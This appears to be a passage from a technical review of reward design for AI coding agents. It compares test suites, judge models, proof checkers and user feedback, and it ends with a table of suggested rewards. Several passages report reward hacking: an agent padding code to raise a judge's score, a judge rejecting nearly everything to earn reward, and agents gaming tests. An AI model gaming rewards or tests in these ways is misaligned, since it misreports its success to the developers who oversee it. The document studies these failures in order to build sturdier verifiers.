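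The strongest evaluating model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best attempt 70.4% of the time. Its Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, was 0.579. If there were no ties, it would have ranked about 79% of pairs correctly.

#### From filtering to a live reward

The team then used an evaluator to choose training examples. One of its strongest internal models built programs from descriptions and also graded them. A smaller model, which scored 11.4 before training, learned to imitate the selected attempts.

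| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Selecting attempts improved the score by 1.9 points over a training set of equal size, but using all the attempts did slightly better, though it required more training. The gain from selection is also small compared with the variation during training. The model trained on all the attempts scored 23.1, 21.2 and 24.8 at successive checkpoints, even though each score is an average of three runs.

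This only weakly supports using the evaluator as a live reward, because the evaluator graded a fixed set of attempts once and no agent could learn what it would accept. Filtering also requires less of an evaluator than reinforcement learning does, as the two early judges from Shum and colleagues showed. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked attempts less accurately than Qwen 3.7 Plus (tau of 0.420 against 0.553), yet the attempts it scored at 8 or more had slightly better test results.

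The Qwen team used a judge as a reward during training for web pages. A model plans a series of clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a browser, and another model grades the recording. When judges graded only code and screenshots, the agent learned to write increasingly long code to raise its score. The length stayed stable when the judge graded recordings of the page in use. This suggests that judging a product in use can withstand some training pressure, but a web page is far quicker to inspect than a large program.

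A team that trains its own evaluator should reward evidence as well as correct verdicts. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 85% of the programs a judge saw in training were faulty. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. Its reward rose during training while its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The remedy was to give little reward for a correct rejection unless the judge also supplied an input on which the program demonstrably failed.

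Users' replies are another source of feedback where tests don't exist. The Qwen team had a model label replies from software engineers who used a coding assistant. About 20% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. A model trained using these labels solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained only to imitate the same conversations. Such replies reflect what users want, but they arrive only after people have used the agent, and most express no clear opinion.

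### Do verifiers have to change as agents improve?

The Qwen team judges a reward by three criteria: scalability (whether it is cheap enough to use throughout training), faithfulness (how much of the user's intention it captures) and robustness (how well it resists exploitation by an agent). The team argues that most rewards meet only two. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture only part of the intention. Judging models are scalable and faithful but easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive.

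The criteria are useful, but the ratings depend on the particular tests and judges. Many test suites aren't robust, since Bercovich and colleagues' agents gamed the tests on 18% of terminal tasks. Judges that miss a change in the instructions aren't faithful.

The team also claims that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. It had to update its own monitor regularly as new shortcuts appeared. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge accepted a growing share of false improvements as training went on.

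Other fixed verifiers were more reliable. The strong judge in those experiments showed no upward trend in false improvements. *SWE-Marathon*'s checks stopped all 132 bypasses the audit identified, although no agent was training against them. The proof checker is the best counterexample because the share of correct programs kept rising while Ma and colleagues trained against it.

The team supports its claim with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. But a proof checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any program that comes without a valid proof. It will then reject some correct programs, but it won't accept incorrect ones as long as the checker is sound and the specification is right.

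Writing the specification is then the hard part. For a set of real Python issues, the specifications had a median length of 117 lines, and each described a small model of the relevant behaviour, not the whole project. The trained agent proved the models correct for all of the held-out issues. When it also had to repair the actual project, it resolved 72.5% of them.

The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is a sensible default for judges and incomplete test suites. A team can keep a fixed verifier as long as its error rates stay stable across repeated measurements. Once every attempt passes, the agent can't learn anything more from even a perfect verifier, and the team needs harder tasks rather than a new verifier.

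### Choosing a reward

In the table below, "short" tasks take a person about an hour or involve a few thousand lines of code, and "long" tasks take many hours or involve tens of thousands of lines. Length matters for tests because Zhao and colleagues found the largest gaps between visible and held-out results on large programs. "Often" means that the agent succeeds at least a fifth of the time, and "rarely" means that it succeeds a few percent of the time. When success is that rare, even a good verifier may give most of its rewards to failed attempts.

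These boundaries are rough, and a team's own measurements should override them. Teams training on any of these rewards would also benefit from monitoring the agent's actions for misconduct, as the Qwen team did. If a program can check separate conditions, a method such as VICT can assign credit to the actions that met them.

| Can a program check the result? | Task length | Agent succeeds | Use | Suggested reward | Main cost or risk |
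|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Short | Often | Training | Pass-or-fail tests, after removing unfair ones | Auditing the tasks |
| Yes | Short | Often | Selection or evaluation | Tests, with a judge to rank attempts that tie | One judge call per attempt |
| Yes | Long | Often | Training | Tests of combined features, plus a judge that reads the results | More tests to write and more correct work rejected |
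| Yes | Long | Rarely | Training | Partial credit for checks fixed in advance, a large bonus for finishing, and a larger penalty for tampering | Writing many separate checks |
| Yes | Long | Rarely | Selection or evaluation | Acceptance by both tests and judge, with human review of a sample | Some successes lost |
| No | Short | Often | Training | A judge that can inspect the result, with new human labels as training proceeds | The agent may learn to exploit the judge |
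| No | Long | Rarely | Training | A judge to filter finished attempts, and live rewards only for sub-goals that a program can check | Slower learning, and sub-goals may miss the real aim |
| No | Long | Often or rarely | Selection or evaluation | A judge that inspects and runs the product, corrected with random human checks | Expert time |
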